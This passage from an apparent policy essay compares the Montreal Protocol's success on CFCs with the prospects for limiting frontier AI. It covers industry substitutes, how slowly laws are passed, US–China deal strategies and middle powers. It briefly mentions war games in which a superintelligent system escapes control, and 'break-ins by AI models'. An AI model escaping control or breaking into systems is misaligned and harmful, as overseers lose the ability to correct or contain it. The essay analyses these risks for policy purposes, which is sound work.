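DuPont still tried to avoid going further. In early 1988 its chairman told the Senate in a letter that the evidence didn't "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Weeks later, after an international panel of scientists found that ozone was already thinning, the company said it would stop making CFCs. Under its 1970s promise, DuPont could judge for itself what counted as credible research. By the time it kept the promise, a treaty was in place, the evidence was better and the company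 had a new product. The head of its Freon division spoke that year of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth.

Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies also shaped how far governments could go. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. DuPont spent over $45 million on substitutes in 1989 alone, and rival producers pooled their toxicity tests. As the technology improved, governments turned the treaty's partial cuts into a phase-out. One drawback of industry's influence was that companies rushed into substitutes that also damaged the ozone layer, though less than the chemicals they replaced, despite early warnings from scientists.

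The political change behind all this was fairly small. In 1977 Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency power to protect the ozone layer, and an environmental group sued in 1984 to make it use that power. The Reagan administration negotiated the treaty and the Senate approved it unanimously, without any new coalition. The chemical companies kept their owners, and the Soviet Union and China joined under their existing regimes. In 2018 scientists outside China noticed from air measurements that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China without sending inspectors into factories there, and the emissions then fell sharply.

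| Condition | CFCs in the late 1980s | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable substitute | Yes, at five to ten times the price | Partly, since companies could keep selling existing models |
| Value of what the limit restricts | About $1 billion a year, at thin margins | The main source of frontier companies' expected growth |
| Threat of domestic law | Strong in the United States | Real in some states, weaker in Washington |
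| Trade measures | A ban on trade with non-members | Chip controls, which aim to hold China back |
| Treaty | Yes, with cuts that governments later tightened | None that limits capability |
| Visible harm | The ozone hole | Break-ins by AI models, with limited damage |
| Independent detection | Measurements of the air | Satellites can find data centres but can't see what runs in them |
| Military value | Small | Very large |

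Some of these conditions are stronger for AI. Few industries have a supply chain as narrow as that for advanced chips, so a ban on trade with countries outside an agreement could hurt those countries more than the CFC trade ban did. But the United States hasn't offered to lift its chip controls if China accepts a shared limit.

The biggest difference between AI and CFCs is that AI companies lack a substitute as attractive as DuPont's. DuPont expected to earn more from what replaced CFCs. A frontier AI company under a speed limit could still earn a lot from its current models, and customers would keep buying them if nobody else had anything better, but its investors expect most of its future profit to come from the next model. In this respect, AI seems more like fossil fuels. Climate talks began only a few years after the ozone talks and have achieved far less. In an oral history published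 by ADST, the American negotiator Robert Reinstein links the difference partly to the involvement of industry representatives in the ozone talks. Their involvement probably helped because their companies had substitutes to sell.

### Too slow or too rushed

The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, weeks before the next president takes office. He and his colleagues expect smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, which also allows for a much longer wait. If the shorter forecasts are right, a strategy that depends on a new federal coalition may miss the period when limits matter most.

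Binding rules usually take years to come into force, although legislatures can pass laws quickly. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of the state's first frontier AI bill and a law taking effect. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing its rules to having the power to enforce them on frontier models. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader estimated that an enforceable federal rule would take four to six years, including one or two for an agency to draft it and consider public comments. Another replied that Congress can pass a bill in days during an emergency.

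A crisis can lead to quick legislation, but a law passed in haste can be used in ways few lawmakers foresaw. Congress passed a major accounting law about eight months after Enron collapsed. Three days after the September 11 attacks, it authorised the president to use force against those responsible. Two decades later, presidents were still relying on that short text to use force in countries and against groups that hardly anyone had in mind when Congress voted. A hasty AI law could have the same defect. If it gave one office control over the most capable models, whoever held that office might be able to use them to stop anyone from taking that control away.

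Another risk of waiting for a disaster is that governments may become willing to act only after they have lost the ability to. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games about AI. The American and Chinese players have often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a superintelligent system had escaped control and it was too late. The games are a useful warning, although the players knew what the exercise was about, which might make them quicker to cooperate than real leaders. They might also be more careless with imaginary economies than leaders would be with real ones.

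*The scramble* describes a hypothetical emergency meeting at which a president tries to catch up. The president would have to ask how dangerous it is to proceed, how many extra months the country needs and how far ahead of China it is. Officials could answer some of these questions years earlier. Legislators could also draft a bill before the next incident that includes an expiry date and court review. That would make it easier to act quickly without granting permanent powers.

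The Hugging Face break-in created a small opportunity of this kind. It helped prompt the executives' calls for a slowdown, but the federal government's main response was an accord without penalties.

Legislators would probably move faster if they thought AI decided elections. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But neither question measured how people rank AI against prices, health care or immigration. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, so a voter who agrees has no obvious party to support. In the midterms, opposition to data centres won votes more clearly than support for AI safety did.

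Voters may respond to an issue that safety advocates don't expect. Kokotajlo says that nearly everyone he knew expected jobs to dominate public concern about AI, and few predicted anger over the water that data centres use. A coalition formed over water use and electricity bills could still slow the industry by blocking data centres, but it might lose interest once companies found cleaner sites.

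### America first, or a deal with China first?

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, puts an international deal ahead of serious domestic regulation. Washington and Beijing would declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and publish their AI research. Each would also be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down, for example because the American ones were in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The authors put the chance of anything like this happening at 5% to 20%. According to Friedman, they also think a signed deal would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

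Within weeks, members of the group began to think the plan's steps might be in the wrong order. Kokotajlo accepted a criticism from researcher Richard Ngo and said the plan had been "too DC-brained" because it conceded that the United States couldn't regulate AI until others did. He now favors regulating at home first, seeing whether China races ahead, and seeking a deal if it does.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that the domestic part could begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could then resume training under rules on how they use their chips, or under a rule that they automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Once there were enough competent assessors, the government could limit the risk directly, for instance to a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. They admit this last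 option would be less robust against a malicious or incompetent government, because judgements of risk are subjective.

Kokotajlo suggests a simpler rule for the near term. Frontier companies now use perhaps half their computing power for research and training. He guesses that progress would slow by 25% to 50% if the law limited that share to 20% and left the rest for customers.

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would catch up. The Center for American Progress reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that Chinese companies progress partly by copying American ideas, training on the outputs of American models and stealing secrets, so a slower America would give them less to copy. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, goes further and describes the United States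 as the only country that can produce a frontier model. This is a good argument for a modest slowdown, but it weakens as the slowdown gets longer, because Chinese companies that can no longer copy would have more reason to do their own research.

The ozone treaty offers some support for passing domestic limits first. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) argues that the United States used the treaty to impose a level of protection it already enforced on the rest of the world. American producers had lost sales to European rivals under the US aerosol ban, so they had a reason to want those rivals bound too. A domestic limit on AI might similarly lead OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby for a deal with China. But they might also lobby to repeal the limit, which would be quicker. And a producer like DuPont could recover lost sales, whereas an AI company or a country that lost its lead at the wrong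 moment might never regain it.

Domestic rules still look like the better place to start. They would reduce some risks even if China never signed an agreement, and they would produce the auditors and measuring tools that an international deal would need. Friedman, who is much more sceptical of Plan A, also recommends stronger domestic regulation, alongside narrow agreements with limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. Preparing for a deal needn't wait for Congress. Kokotajlo points out that chip smuggling could wreck a deal even if both governments wanted it, because China couldn't prove where its chips were if it didn't know.

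### What middle powers can do

Friedman also criticises Plan A for treating other countries as convenient locations, even though several control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI systems need. Together these countries could make their exports conditional on safety rules, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

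Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would find it hard to use their power over the chip supply chain against Washington. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and the Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China largely at American urging. Friedman expects such countries to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the industry, so they could complicate an agreement as easily as enforce one. The EU is more independent because it controls access to a market the AI companies want, but it has already postponed some of its own AI rules.

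Countries without chip factories can still test models, host inspections and draft treaty language before the large powers are ready to use it. Their allies outside government are poorly coordinated. Pielemeier found that relatively few people had signed more than one of four open letters on AI published between July and October 2026. The letter on human rights had 84 signatories, mainly from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of what he calls the global majority. Its priorities differed from those of the letters by company staff and evaluators.

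In the ozone talks, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for deep cuts with the support of the United States, while most of Europe resisted. Middle powers that want binding limits on AI don't yet have the support of the United States or China.
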